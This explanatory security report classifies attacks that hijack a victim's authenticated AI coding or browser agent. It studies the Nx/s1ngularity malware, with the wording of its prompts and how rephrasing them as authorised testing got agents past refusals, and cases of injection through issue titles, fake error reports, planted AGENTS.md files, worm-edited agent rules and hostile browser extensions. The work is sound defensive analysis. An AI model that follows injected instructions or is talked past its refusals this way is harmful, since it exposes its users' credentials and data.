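# Classifying attacks that use a victim's authenticated AI agent rather than altering the model

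## What it means to use a victim's agent instead of altering its model

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions through tools. People install agents on their computers or connect them to their email, code repositories and company systems, where the agents read files, run commands and call services with their owners' permissions. An attacker who gets someone else's agent to act gains access to whatever that agent can reach, without having to alter the model. Such attacks fall between tampering with machine learning systems and ordinary computer intrusion, so security teams disagree about what to call them. Classifying them requires understanding the parts of an agent.

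### The parts of an installed agent

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to fix a failing test and push the repair to the team's GitHub repository. The model does the reasoning, but on its own it can only produce text. The software around the model, called the harness, loads the model's instructions, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. It first assembles the text the model will work from: standing instructions from Anthropic, a file of project conventions that the developer keeps in the repository, notes from earlier sessions, and the request itself.

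The model replies with a tool call, a request for other software to act. Here the first call is to run the test suite. The harness runs it, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the same cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tool calls and writes a message to the user (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). For a failing test, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the likely calls as running the tests, reading the error, finding and reading the source files, editing them, and running the tests again. Other tools come from outside the product, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools and data.

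Pushing the repair requires a credential, meaning a password, token, key or logged-in session that a service accepts as proof of identity. The developer's machine already holds one for GitHub, so GitHub accepts the agent's push as the developer's own. The agent also has credentials for its Anthropic account and for any MCP servers the developer has connected. Anthropic stores Claude Code's keys and tokens in the system's Keychain where it can on a Mac, and in a file that only the user's account can read on Linux. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy attaches the GitHub credential to outgoing traffic, so the credential never enters the machine where the agent runs. An agent can evidently use a login without holding the credential, though on a personal computer the credential is usually on the same machine as the agent.

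Permission settings decide which tool calls run without a person's approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks before it edits files or runs most commands. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. These settings restrict the agent less than they appear to. Anthropic says the agent's terminal access covers "any command you could run". The limit on writing outside the project folder is only an approval prompt, and once the developer approves a shell command, that command can write anywhere the developer's account can. Codex's sandbox enforces limits on file and network access, but Bolin notes that it covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

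### Alteration, jailbreaking and injection

Model alteration means changing a model's weights or training data so that the model itself behaves differently. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), separates data poisoning, in which the attacker adds or changes training samples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. Either can plant a backdoor, which changes the model's output only when a chosen pattern appears in the input.

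Jailbreaking leaves a model's weights unchanged. The attacker words a request so that the model does something it was trained to refuse. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Living Off the LLM*, asked a small Google model, Gemma 3, for code to exploit a known vulnerability. It refused, then complied when they recast the request as defensive research. Without any persuasion, the same model wrote a function to list every file on a disk. Much of what an intruder wants from an agent is similar work, such as searching, reading and copying, so an attack through an agent may not need a jailbreak.

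Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker supplies or adds to the user's input, and indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls indirect injection "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. Injection is possible because the harness gives the model the developer's request and the contents of a stranger's file as one body of text, and models do not reliably tell the two apart. Unlike a jailbreak, which gets a model to break the model developer's rules, an injection makes an agent act against its user's wishes, and the resulting action may break none of those rules.

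Researchers do not use these names consistently. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a "supply-chain" form of prompt injection, which covers hostile text both in training datasets and in the documents an agent looks up while it works. Only the poisoned training data alters the model, so a reader cannot tell from an attack's name alone whether it does.

### Sorting attacks by what the attacker changes

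A more reliable test is to ask what the attacker changed. They may have changed the model's weights, or the agent's lasting state, which is the memory, configuration and skill files (saved instructions for particular tasks) that carry over between sessions. They may have changed only the context of one session, which is the text the model is working from at that moment. Or they may have changed nothing, and just started the agent and given it a task.

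If an attacker alters a model's weights, everyone who runs that copy gets the altered behaviour, whatever harness they use. Cleaning up files on one laptop won't fix it.

Hostile text in a session's context lasts a much shorter time, because each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, the working memory that holds the conversation, file contents and command output. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, dividing an agent's memory into a short-term part in the context window and a long-term part in outside storage. However, the effects of the agent's actions, such as a sent email, outlast the session. The harness also keeps a transcript on disk, so a developer who resumes yesterday's session reloads its history, which can include hostile text the agent read.

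Session context can also become lasting state. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with persistent memory, splits the attack into an exposure session and a later trigger session. In the exposure session, the agent reads the attacker's instruction in outside content or in a request from a low-privilege collaborator. The attacker can't access the memory store directly, so they rely on the agent, or on the user's authorisation, to save the instruction as a standing rule. By the trigger session, the original text is gone, but the saved rule can steer how the agent carries out a legitimate task from the user.

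How to classify attacks that leave lasting changes in an agent's state is disputed, because they alter the agent but not the model. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, make the case for treating them as a separate class. They define an agent's "self-state" as the resources that, if changed, can influence its future decisions, tool use or retained knowledge. They explicitly exclude attacks on the weights, and the model may even run on a remote server that the attacker never touches.

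These attacks are hard to block because the agent has to write to some of the same files in its normal work. Chen and colleagues formalize this by defining π(x) as all the information available to a given security policy about an operation x: which account issued it, which file it touches, and what kind of operation it is. If an attacker-induced write *a* and a legitimate update *ℓ* satisfy π(*a*) = π(*ℓ*), the policy must allow both or block both. They do not claim that every attack overlaps in this way. But in their tests on Linux, file-level controls either left other routes to the same change open or blocked the matching legitimate updates too, and detectors that covered most of the attacks also flagged a good deal of normal activity. Restoring from protected backups repaired every corruption they tested, provided someone could pick a backup from before the attack.

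Poisoning an agent's memory file differs from altering its model because the two require different fixes. Replacing the model would leave a poisoned memory file in place, and restoring the file would leave a backdoor in the weights. The difference hardly matters to the user, who in either case sees the assistant's behavior change and stay changed. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey that sorts attacks on agents into eight classes, also separates memory poisoning from backdoors and from prompt injection. It assigns an attack to the memory class only when the attack cannot work without poisoning the stored state, and not when memory merely delivers the instructions. That rule seems right, but it leaves hard cases, such as an instruction that sits in memory for a month and fires once, which arguably fits both descriptions.

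Changes to skill and configuration files are also borderline cases. Google Cloud points out that an agent's configuration files define its permissions, its tool connections and the outside addresses it contacts, so changing them can widen what the agent is allowed to do as well as what it tends to do. The security company CyberProof describes a live incident in which an attacker used a legitimate, digitally signed coding agent to steal credentials. The attacker exploited the agent's trust in an installed skill package, and CyberProof found no vulnerability in the agent software itself.

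The remaining kind of attacker changes nothing and calls the agent just as the victim would. This attacker can already run programs as the victim, perhaps after a phishing email. The malware in the Nx package attack of August 2025 used coding agents on developers' machines this way. Fleshman and Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, tested a related case with Gemini Nano, the small language model that Google supplies with its Chrome browser. Working from an ordinary user account, with only software already on the machine and a script of their own, they had the model read a password from a synthetic webcam photograph, unlock an encrypted archive, find the file inside that held a private key, and copy it to a staging folder. The model finished in 82 per cent of trials (41 of 50) when given an explicit numbered plan, and in 60 per cent when given only an open-ended goal.

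In this experiment, Gemini Nano was a bare model, and the two researchers wrote the harness around it. They used its ability to read and sort, and any authority came from the user account they were assumed to control. An installed agent also gives an attacker a harness, tools and logins to other services.

### Living off the land

Security practitioners have long used the term "living off the land" for attacks that use trusted tools already on the victim's system instead of bringing new malware. CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American and allied partners, explains that this approach appeals to attackers because defenders are less likely to detect or block tools that are "already deployed and trusted in the environment".

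A typical example is PsExec, which Windows administrators use to run commands on other machines in their network. Many organisations therefore exempt it broadly from their security rules. An intruder with a foothold on one machine can use it to move to the next, and the log entries look like routine administration. Such tactics are common and sometimes serious. CISA (2023) and its partners warned of Chinese state-sponsored actors who used built-in network administration tools in this way. Oesch and colleagues cite the Russian group Sandworm, which used an industrial control system's own functions to trip a Ukrainian substation's circuit breakers in 2022.

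An installed agent fits the pattern closely. It is trusted, often signed by its vendor and on the company's list of approved software. It is also already logged in, and can give an intruder more access than most of the older tools. A command shell gives the intruder the user's rights on one machine, while an agent may also have working connections to email, code hosting and company databases. A theft can also look much like a coding agent's normal work, which involves reading many files and running commands that the user did not type.

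The comparison fails in a few places. A model might refuse a request, which PsExec never does, and Oesch and colleagues argue that organisations should count a well-trained refusal as a security feature. An agent whose model runs in the cloud also sends traffic to a provider that can monitor it and revoke the account. Fleshman and Lucas chose a local model partly because it removes both obstacles. Some attacks through an agent also fall outside the usual sense of living off the land, which assumes that the intruder is already inside. With indirect prompt injection, an attacker can use a web page to direct the victim's tools without ever having run a program on the victim's machine.

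### What depends on the classification

Each kind of change calls for a different repair, and so for different people. It also changes what a security test has to cover.

| What the attacker changed | Who can repair it | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or training data | The model's developer, by retraining or withdrawing the model | The origin of the data and model files; behaviour on suspected triggers |
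| Lasting state | Whoever runs the machine, by restoring clean files | What may write to memory, configuration and skill files |
| One session's context | The agent's operator, by ending the session and reversing its actions where possible | Resistance to injection; approval rules for consequential tool calls |
| Nothing | The incident-response team, by removing the intruder | Which programs may start the agent; monitoring of the machine |

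Misclassifying an attack can lead a company to test the wrong control. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) groups possible controls into those on the model, those on the surrounding agent system and those that rely on human oversight. Training a model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages improves a model-level control, but it does very little to stop an intruder who opens a session and types the request, because the agent treats that request as the user's.

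The label also affects whether anyone records a flaw. Chrome checks that a person has clicked before it downloads its model. Fleshman and Lucas reported two ways around this check to Google, which marked the report "Won't Fix". Chrome's published threat model excludes attackers who can already run code as the user, because such code "can do anything you can do". The security company Silverfort reported, in *Skipping the lock*, that any program running under the user's account on a Mac can silently read Claude Code's stored credentials, including those for connected MCP servers. Anthropic similarly maintains that this is not a vulnerability, according to Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS*. Both vendors have a point, since an intruder with that much access has many other options, but an organisation that tracks its exposure by counting published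 vulnerabilities will find no entry for either problem.

When a vendor declines to treat something as a flaw, the organisation that runs the software has to defend against it, and Fleshman and Lucas address their advice to those organisations. Of the four Chrome policies they examined, only two fully prevented use of the model. Neither is on by default, and both also disable features that employees may want. Responsibility for losses is harder to assign than responsibility for prevention. A victim who wants the vendor to pay will usually look for a defect, but there may be none to find if the attack changed nothing.

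## A worked case: the Nx package attack of August 2025

Nx is an open-source tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects. Developers download it several million times a week from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. In August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx that stole credentials from the computers that installed them. If the malware found a coding agent on the computer, it also ran the agent with a prompt to look for more files worth stealing.

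The attacker gave the agents a task without changing their models, memory or configuration. The attack is unusually easy to study because the malware publicly posted the data it stole, including any replies from the agents, and several security companies collected copies before GitHub took the posts down.

### How the attacker got Nx's publishing token

Published accounts disagree about when and how the attack began. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) dates it to mid-September and blames a phishing campaign against npm package maintainers. The Nx team's security advisory, reprinted in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), dates it to late August and blames a flaw in an automated workflow. The advisory is the better source because it has a timeline to the minute, based partly on GitHub's audit logs, and the team reproduced the attack. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent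 npm supply chain compromises* (2025) gives the same cause and dates the attack to 26 August. Okta may have confused it with another npm attack from the same period.

On 21 August the Nx team added a workflow to check the titles of pull requests, which are proposed changes that anyone can submit to an open-source project. The workflow inserted each title into a shell command in order to print it. If someone wrote a command in the title, GitHub's servers would run it. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, the project's postmortem, lists three conditions that made this dangerous:

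- The workflow ran with the Nx repository's permissions, even when the pull request came from an outsider.
- The repository still had an old GitHub default that let workflows write to it as well as read it. GitHub had switched to read-only for new repositories in February 2023, but had not updated existing ones.
- Another program could start the project's publishing workflow through GitHub's programming interface.

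An agent may have written the flawed workflow. Xebia's *GitHub Actions learnings from the recent Nx hack* points to a "Generated with Claude Code" mark on it, and Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) also attributes it to Claude Code. Who or what wrote the workflow does not affect how to classify what happened later on victims' computers. A developer could have made the same mistake by hand, and the people who approved the change did not catch it.

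Someone pointed out the flaw on X that same night. The team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour, after a review described in the advisory as "cursory". They thought the risk was small because the title check had no access to secrets. But GitHub runs this kind of workflow from whichever branch a pull request targets, and older branches of Nx still contained it.

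On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request with commands in its title, probably against one of those older branches. The commands ran with a token that gave write access to most of the repository, but not to the protected main branch. The attacker used this token to start the publishing workflow with altered code, which sent Nx's npm publishing token to an outside address. Anyone with the publishing token could release new versions of Nx outside the project's own release process.

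### The malicious releases

Two days later, on 26 August, the attacker used the token to publish 19 malicious versions of eight Nx packages between 6:32 and 8:37 pm US Eastern time. None had provenance, a signed record that a package came from the project's own build system. Recent genuine versions did, so its absence later helped the team work out what had happened, but npm installs packages with or without it.

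A user reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30 pm, but no one on the team noticed until 9:58. At 10:44, a little over four hours after the first release, npm removed most of the malicious versions. Two of the smaller packages stayed up until the next morning.

Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. The project also makes Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code. At the time, the extension fetched the newest version of Nx whenever it started, to check the version number. According to the advisory on OSV, opening the editor that evening was enough to run the malware.

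### What the install script did

An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it. Kurmi (2025) published the full malicious script in *s1ngularity*, and the code shows which parts of the theft involved an agent.

The script quit immediately on Windows. On a Mac or Linux machine, it first copied the environment variables, which are settings available to running programs and often include passwords and service keys. It then checked for the command-line versions of the agents Claude Code, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. It ran each agent it found with permission prompts switched off, and asked it to search the computer for files likely to contain secrets and list their locations in a text file. The agent did not have to open the files or send them anywhere, and later versions of the request told it not to.

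The script carried out the remaining steps with ordinary code. Once the agents had finished or run out of time, it got the user's login token from GitHub's command-line tool and read the settings file where npm keeps its token. It added a shutdown command to the files that run whenever the user opens a terminal, which was sabotage and gained the attacker no data. Then it copied the contents of every file on the agents' list.

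Finally, the script used the stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's own account and uploaded everything to it. The repositories' names began with "s1ngularity-repository", so many people call this the s1ngularity attack. The script had encoded the data, but anyone could reverse the encoding. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, note that the upload depended on a GitHub command-line login. On computers without one, the malware still gathered secrets but could not send them out.

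Because the attacker used victims' accounts, they did not need their own server, which investigators might have traced. This also exposed the data to everyone else. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), an early report from the cloud security company, estimates that the repositories were public for about eight hours before GitHub disabled them on 27 August.

### How often the agents produced a list

GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, examined the uploaded data and found 366 systems on which the malware had targeted agents. An agent wrote the file the script asked for on 95 of them (26 per cent). GitGuardian suggests that many of the other agents refused, since some replied that they would not help with what looked like credential theft.

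Some of the 271 failures were certainly refusals, but others had more mundane causes. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, a later and more detailed analysis, found agents that could not run because the user's account was out of credit, the login did not work or the MCP settings were faulty. Claude Code sometimes stopped because the user had never approved running it without permission prompts. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because Gemini limits itself to its working folder by default. The script also cut each agent off after a set time, so some may have been too slow to finish. Gooding and colleagues found that this limit was ten times longer in some packages than in others.

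Wiz also measured refusals directly and found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests and Gemini a smaller share. If the agents had refused on a quarter of GitGuardian's 366 systems, that would be about 92 refusals, or a third of the 271 failures. This estimate is rough because the two companies worked from different samples, but it suggests that refusals were a minority of the failures.

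The 95 apparent successes are also doubtful, because an agent could write the file without putting anything useful in it. Wiz found many cases where the agent had searched only Nx's own folder and listed the same 14 or 15 harmless files. The figure of 95 is also not the total for the whole attack. Wiz found uploaded files from 225 users in its own sample.

Wiz estimates that, overall, the agents led to a successful theft of data in "under a quarter of cases". It does not specify whether that means a quarter of all victims or only of those with an agent, so the figure does not necessarily confirm GitGuardian's 26 per cent. Wiz also found that about half of victims had an agent, while GitGuardian put the share at a third.

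### How the wording changed the result

The attacker rewrote the request several times during those two hours. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025), head of research at the security company Safety, obtained 11 of the 19 malicious versions and found four different requests in them. McCarty then tried each request with Gemini and Claude on a Mac, with permission prompts off as in the attack. The table gives the success rates from McCarty's summary.

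| First released (26 August, US Eastern) | What the request asked for | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:32 pm | Cryptocurrency wallets, keys and password files | 100% | 0% |
| 7:54 pm | Text files of many kinds, described as authorised security testing | 50% | 100% |
| 8:17 pm | Text and configuration files, described as an ordinary file search | 0% | 20% |
| 8:37 pm | Configuration files only, leaving out source code | 50% | 50% |

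Claude refused the first request every time, saying that cataloguing wallets and private keys could be malicious. Once the request no longer mentioned wallets and included a claim that the task was part of an authorised test, Claude listed 181,071 files. This count is a poor measure of how many secrets were at risk, because the request covered ordinary text files and Claude listed them from all over the system.

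Most of the later failures in these tests were not refusals. Gemini agreed to the search in the third request but found nothing, because McCarty had started it in an empty folder. It then saved an empty list there because it could not write to the location the script would check. In the real attack, this would have looked the same as a refusal. Claude once saved an empty list in the right place, which GitGuardian's method would count as a success.

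The percentages are approximate. The 20 per cent figure is two runs out of ten. For the fourth request, McCarty describes Gemini creating the file in two runs out of five, which is 40 per cent. He also describes Claude finding 89 files every time it ran, which does not fit a rate of 50 per cent. Starting in an empty folder also made the agents look less useful than they might have been on a victim's machine, where the malware often ran inside a real project. McCarty notes, when discussing Gemini and the second request, that an agent that never left the current folder could still have found any credentials stored there.

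Wiz found that the second request's use of "penetration testing", meaning an authorised attempt to break into a system, led to refusals on victims' machines, but McCarty's Claude accepted the request. Wiz's evidence is better for what happened in August because it comes from many victims' computers, while McCarty used one Mac and published in September. Different model versions or settings could explain the disagreement. Wiz and McCarty also disagree about which request Nx version 21.7.0 contained. Wiz lists it under the penetration-testing request, but McCarty found the plain file search in it.

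The attacker does not seem to have tested much beforehand. McCarty concludes that they were experimenting on victims in real time, because the third request failed in most of the test runs but was still released to the public. The low success rate therefore partly reflects the attacker's haste, and a better-prepared attacker might have had more success with the same agents.

### The damage in three phases

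Wiz divides the attack into three phases. In the first, the malware publicly leaked the secrets of more than 1,700 users. The leak included over 2,000 distinct secrets that Wiz describes as verified, and GitGuardian's count was similar, at 2,349. More people may have run the malware, because both companies could count only those whose data reached GitHub.

Taking down the repositories did not revoke the credentials in them. On the morning of 28 August, more than a day after GitHub had removed the data, almost 90 per cent of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked. This made possible a second phase, in which an attacker began using the tokens later that day to log in to victims' accounts, rename their private repositories and make them public. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to organisations, and over 6,700 exposed repositories. GitGuardian counted 10,767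 repositories, so we should treat Wiz's number as a minimum. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, and by the evening of 30 August only about 5 per cent still worked.

The third phase was much narrower. From the evening of 31 August, two compromised accounts published more than 500 repositories that all belonged to one organisation.

### How much the agents mattered

The script stole the environment variables, the GitHub token and the npm token without help from an agent. Other files could reach the attacker only if an agent listed them. These included SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cryptocurrency wallets and files of saved passwords. The script that Kurmi published has no search of its own for wallets or SSH keys, although early reports often list all of these together as things the malware stole.

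Wiz examined more than 20,000 files that victims' agents had helped to leak and found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, less than 5 per cent of the first-phase total. Most of these secrets were for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data, which was the goal of the first request.

Counting secrets could understate the agents' role, since a single cloud key can do more harm than a hundred expired passwords, but the worst known consequences came from the GitHub tokens, which the second phase depended on entirely. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes an employee at one company who opened a code editor with Nx Console installed. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token and also tried to search the computer with an agent. Within three days, intruders had used the token to get from the company's GitHub account to full control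 of its Amazon cloud, where they copied files and shut down production systems. Nothing in Google's account of those later steps depends on what the agent found.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) also treats the agents as secondary. It classifies the malware, which Google calls QUIETVAULT, as a stealer of GitHub and npm tokens that also uses agents to look for other secrets.

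The attacker would probably have stolen more without the agents. In one of McCarty's tests, Gemini carried out the request by running a standard file-search command. The attacker could have put a similar command in the script, where it would have worked on every infected machine, including the half or more that had no agent. This would also have avoided failures caused by agents refusing the request or running out of credit.

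The usual argument for using an agent is that it can adapt to an unfamiliar computer and, like other living-off-the-land tools, might avoid detection. Wiz acknowledges both advantages but notes that using an agent also makes an attack less reliable. There is no sign that the agents hid this attack. Gooding and colleagues report that their company's scanner flagged the packages soon after release, and Kurmi's company's monitoring tool flagged unexpected connections to GitHub when he ran one of the packages. Both companies sell the tools they describe, but the script's other behaviour was conspicuous enough to make their claims believable.

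The agents also gave the attacker no new permissions on the computer, because the script was already running as the user. The script never prompted the agents to use their connections to email, company databases or other services.

The Nx team therefore fixed its release process. Strumpflohner reports that the project stopped using npm tokens to publish, began requiring a person to approve each release, and now checks where a new version came from before Nx Console runs it. Google Cloud recommends that companies whose employees might install a similar package block install scripts or isolate them from the rest of the machine. It also advises monitoring agents as closely as administrators' command-line tools and treating a sudden request to list sensitive files as a warning sign.

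## How an attacker's instructions reach someone else's agent

The Nx malware was already running on the victim's computer when it called an agent. Other attackers have needed much less, in some cases only a free GitHub account. How much they need depends mostly on where their instruction enters. It can come from something the agent reads, a file the harness loads at start-up, material the agent fetches by mistake, other software on the machine, or malware that calls the agent directly. Some of the cases below are real incidents, and others are demonstrations by security companies and academics, which prove that a route works but not that criminals use it.

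### Content the agent reads

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up another agent, running Anthropic's Claude, to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) filed on the project's GitHub page. The workflow put each issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

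The mistake resembles the one in Nx's workflow, where GitHub's servers ran the title of a pull request as a command. At Cline, a model had to read the title and act on it, but this gave little protection. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the Cline flaw, tested a copy of the repository with a title that told the agent to install a package before carrying on (*Clinejection*, 2026). The agent complied in every attempt. The package's install script ran immediately, so the model had no chance to inspect it.

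The agent's GitHub token could not change Cline's code, but workflows in a GitHub repository share a cache, and Cline's nightly release workflow loaded files from it. An attacker with code running in the issue-sorting workflow could push the genuine files out of the cache and leave altered ones for the release workflow to run. The release workflow held Cline's publishing tokens, and the tokens for nightly builds also worked for the main product.

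Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. On 17 February someone used that token to publish cline@2.3.0. The only change to the program's files was an added install script, which put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer. Likhith (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the release. Cline says the attacker delivered no malicious code and took no user data.

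The stolen token and the unauthorised release are certain, but prompt injection through an issue title is only the most likely explanation of how the thief got in. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, perhaps using a tool he had published himself, and calls the issue-sorting agent "the most obvious path". Cline explains how an attacker could have used an issue title but does not identify the issue. If this explanation is right, every credential in the chain belonged to Cline. The people who installed the release were victims of an ordinary bad update, and the only sign they could have noticed was a program they had not asked for.

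A similar attack can reach an agent on a developer's own machine. In June 2026 Tenet Security, an AI agent security company, demonstrated an attack it calls "agentjacking" using Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. Anyone can use the key to send reports, but not to read them. *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the attacker copies the key and sends a fake error report containing text formatted to look like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetches the fake report over MCP and runs the attacker's code with the developer's privileges. To the developer, the agent appears to be doing the job they gave it.

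Tenet reports that this worked 85 per cent of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. It is less clear where the tests took place. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) mentions more than 100 agents "in controlled testing" and confirmed cases at real organisations. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026), assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, which would be much stronger evidence.

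Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed because they have a public key that accepts reports from strangers, which is how Sentry is supposed to work. An organisation is at risk only if its developers also connect an agent to Sentry, which the count does not cover. After Tenet reported the problem on 3 June, Sentry added a content filter. SC Media notes that a broader fix remains difficult because agents treat untrusted output as commands.

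Hostile content can also steer agents that aren't used for programming. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* demonstration, a calendar invitation caused the agent in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to open the user's 1Password vault on the web. The agent then revealed the stored passwords and sent them to an outside address. The agent opened the vault with the user's own login, so the attacker only needed to be able to send an invitation.

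### Files the harness treats as instructions

In all of these cases the attacker's text arrived as data, and the model wrongly followed it. But the harness presents the contents of some files, such as AGENTS.md, to the model as guidance from the user. AGENTS.md is a common name for a project's conventions file, and Codex looks for it in the folder where it starts. An attacker who can plant one does not need the model to mistake data for instructions.

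In October 2026 Forever Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack, reported a real case in *Markdown Is the New Executable*. Its software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious npm package. The company traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, written to look like ordinary engineering notes. The file made the agent rewrite its own configuration. According to Forever, the agent could then install malware or hand over its login token.

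Nobody knew how the file got there. Forever thinks a website put it there, since a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking and can choose its name and contents. The researchers built a page that did this and completed the attack on both Codex and Claude Code. For Codex, they used the customer's actual file inside an isolated virtual machine. Their test shows that a website could have planted the file, but another program could also have put it there, or the customer could have unpacked it from an archive. Forever's executive summary obscures this uncertainty by describing delivery from a website and then adding that the company caught it on a real machine.

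The attack also depends on the user starting an agent in the Downloads folder. Forever says this happens at about half of its customers. In the same post, it says that half of the companies it measured have employees who use these agents at all. If both figures describe the same companies, nearly every company with a coding agent has someone running it in Downloads, which is hard to believe because Downloads seems an odd place to work.

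A planted file changes the agent's lasting state, so the next session in that folder will load it again. Any configuration the agent has already rewritten also needs repair. Forever argues that vendors have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as intended.

Malware also writes to these files. Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which spreads through malicious packages on npm and on PyPI, the main registry for Python. On a developer's computer, the worm searches by name for the settings of Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other coding tools. For tools that take written rules, such as Cursor and Copilot, it adds text instructing the model to run the worm's program at the start of each session without telling the user.

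Tenable, a security company, found this by analysing the worm's code, and does not say how many agents followed the instructions. Editing the files helped the worm persist, because someone who removes the malicious package may not check the agent's rules. The edits gave the worm no new access, since it was already running as the user. One package also contained a comment full of requests about nuclear and biological weapons, which Tenable believes the worm's creators added so that an AI scanner would refuse to analyse the file.

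### Software running beside the agent

For Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, the worm instead uses start-up hooks, which are commands that developers list for the harness to run whenever a session starts. Developers ordinarily use these hooks for tasks such as checking that the right versions of tools are present. The worm adds its own command to the list and leaves the existing ones alone, so the developer sees a normal session. Each time the agent opens, the worm collects credentials and copies itself to every GitHub repository that the developer's token can reach.

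The harness runs the command without showing it to the model, so the model cannot refuse it. One could reasonably deny that this is an attack through an agent. The Nx malware added a command to the files that run when a user opens a terminal, and the worm does much the same with a different program. Tenable argues that agent settings are a better hiding place because development teams rarely review them.

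Browser extensions can reach an agent without first running code on the computer. In September 2026 Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, a set of demonstrations in which one extension took over the AI assistants in five products: Gemini Live in Chrome, Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), each assistant has a part inside the browser that can do things like read the screen or open files, and this part accepts commands from one trusted web page belonging to the vendor. An extension cannot command it directly but can alter web pages, so Weizman's extension altered the trusted page and sent its commands from there. It needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use.

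Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, distinguishes this "prompt forcing" from ordinary prompt injection. The extension supplies the entire request instead of hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The request appears to come from the vendor's own page, so a model trained to treat text on web pages as untrusted has no particular cue to reject it. In one demonstration, the agent summarised the user's emails and sent them to the attacker.

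In four of the five products, the extension could direct the agent. In Chrome it could not, but it could still read local files, take screenshots and switch on the camera and microphone, so the attacker had the harness's access to the computer without going through the model. Comet gave the attacker the most access, because its agent could read any file on the computer.

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The findings for the other three products have no entry in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, and The Hacker News notes that they rest on Forever's own account. But Forever says that all five vendors paid it a bounty, which suggests that they took the reports seriously. It is slightly unclear whether the user must click anything, because Forever's comparison of the products lists all five attacks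 as needing no clicks, while the article's introduction mentions one. Either way, the victim must already have installed the malicious extension.

The security company LayerX found that Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome accepted messages from any script running on a page it trusted, without checking where the script came from. CyberScoop reported that any other extension, even one with no special permissions, could therefore give Claude hidden instructions.

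In *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026), Weizman expanded the extension attack from the browser to the whole computer. Claude Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their machine. A malicious extension that could control the claude.ai page could also send tasks, even to another computer signed in to the same account. An extension in someone's home browser could therefore run code on their work laptop if they used the same personal Claude account on both.

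The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that the extension in the Dispatch attack could also approve the agent's permission prompts. Such prompts protect the user only if the attacker cannot answer them, and here both the task and the approval went through the same page. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman warns that other Claude features are still designed to let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine.

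### Malware that calls the agent itself

An attacker who can already run programs as the user can start the agent and give it a task, as the Nx malware did, without needing to hide instructions anywhere.

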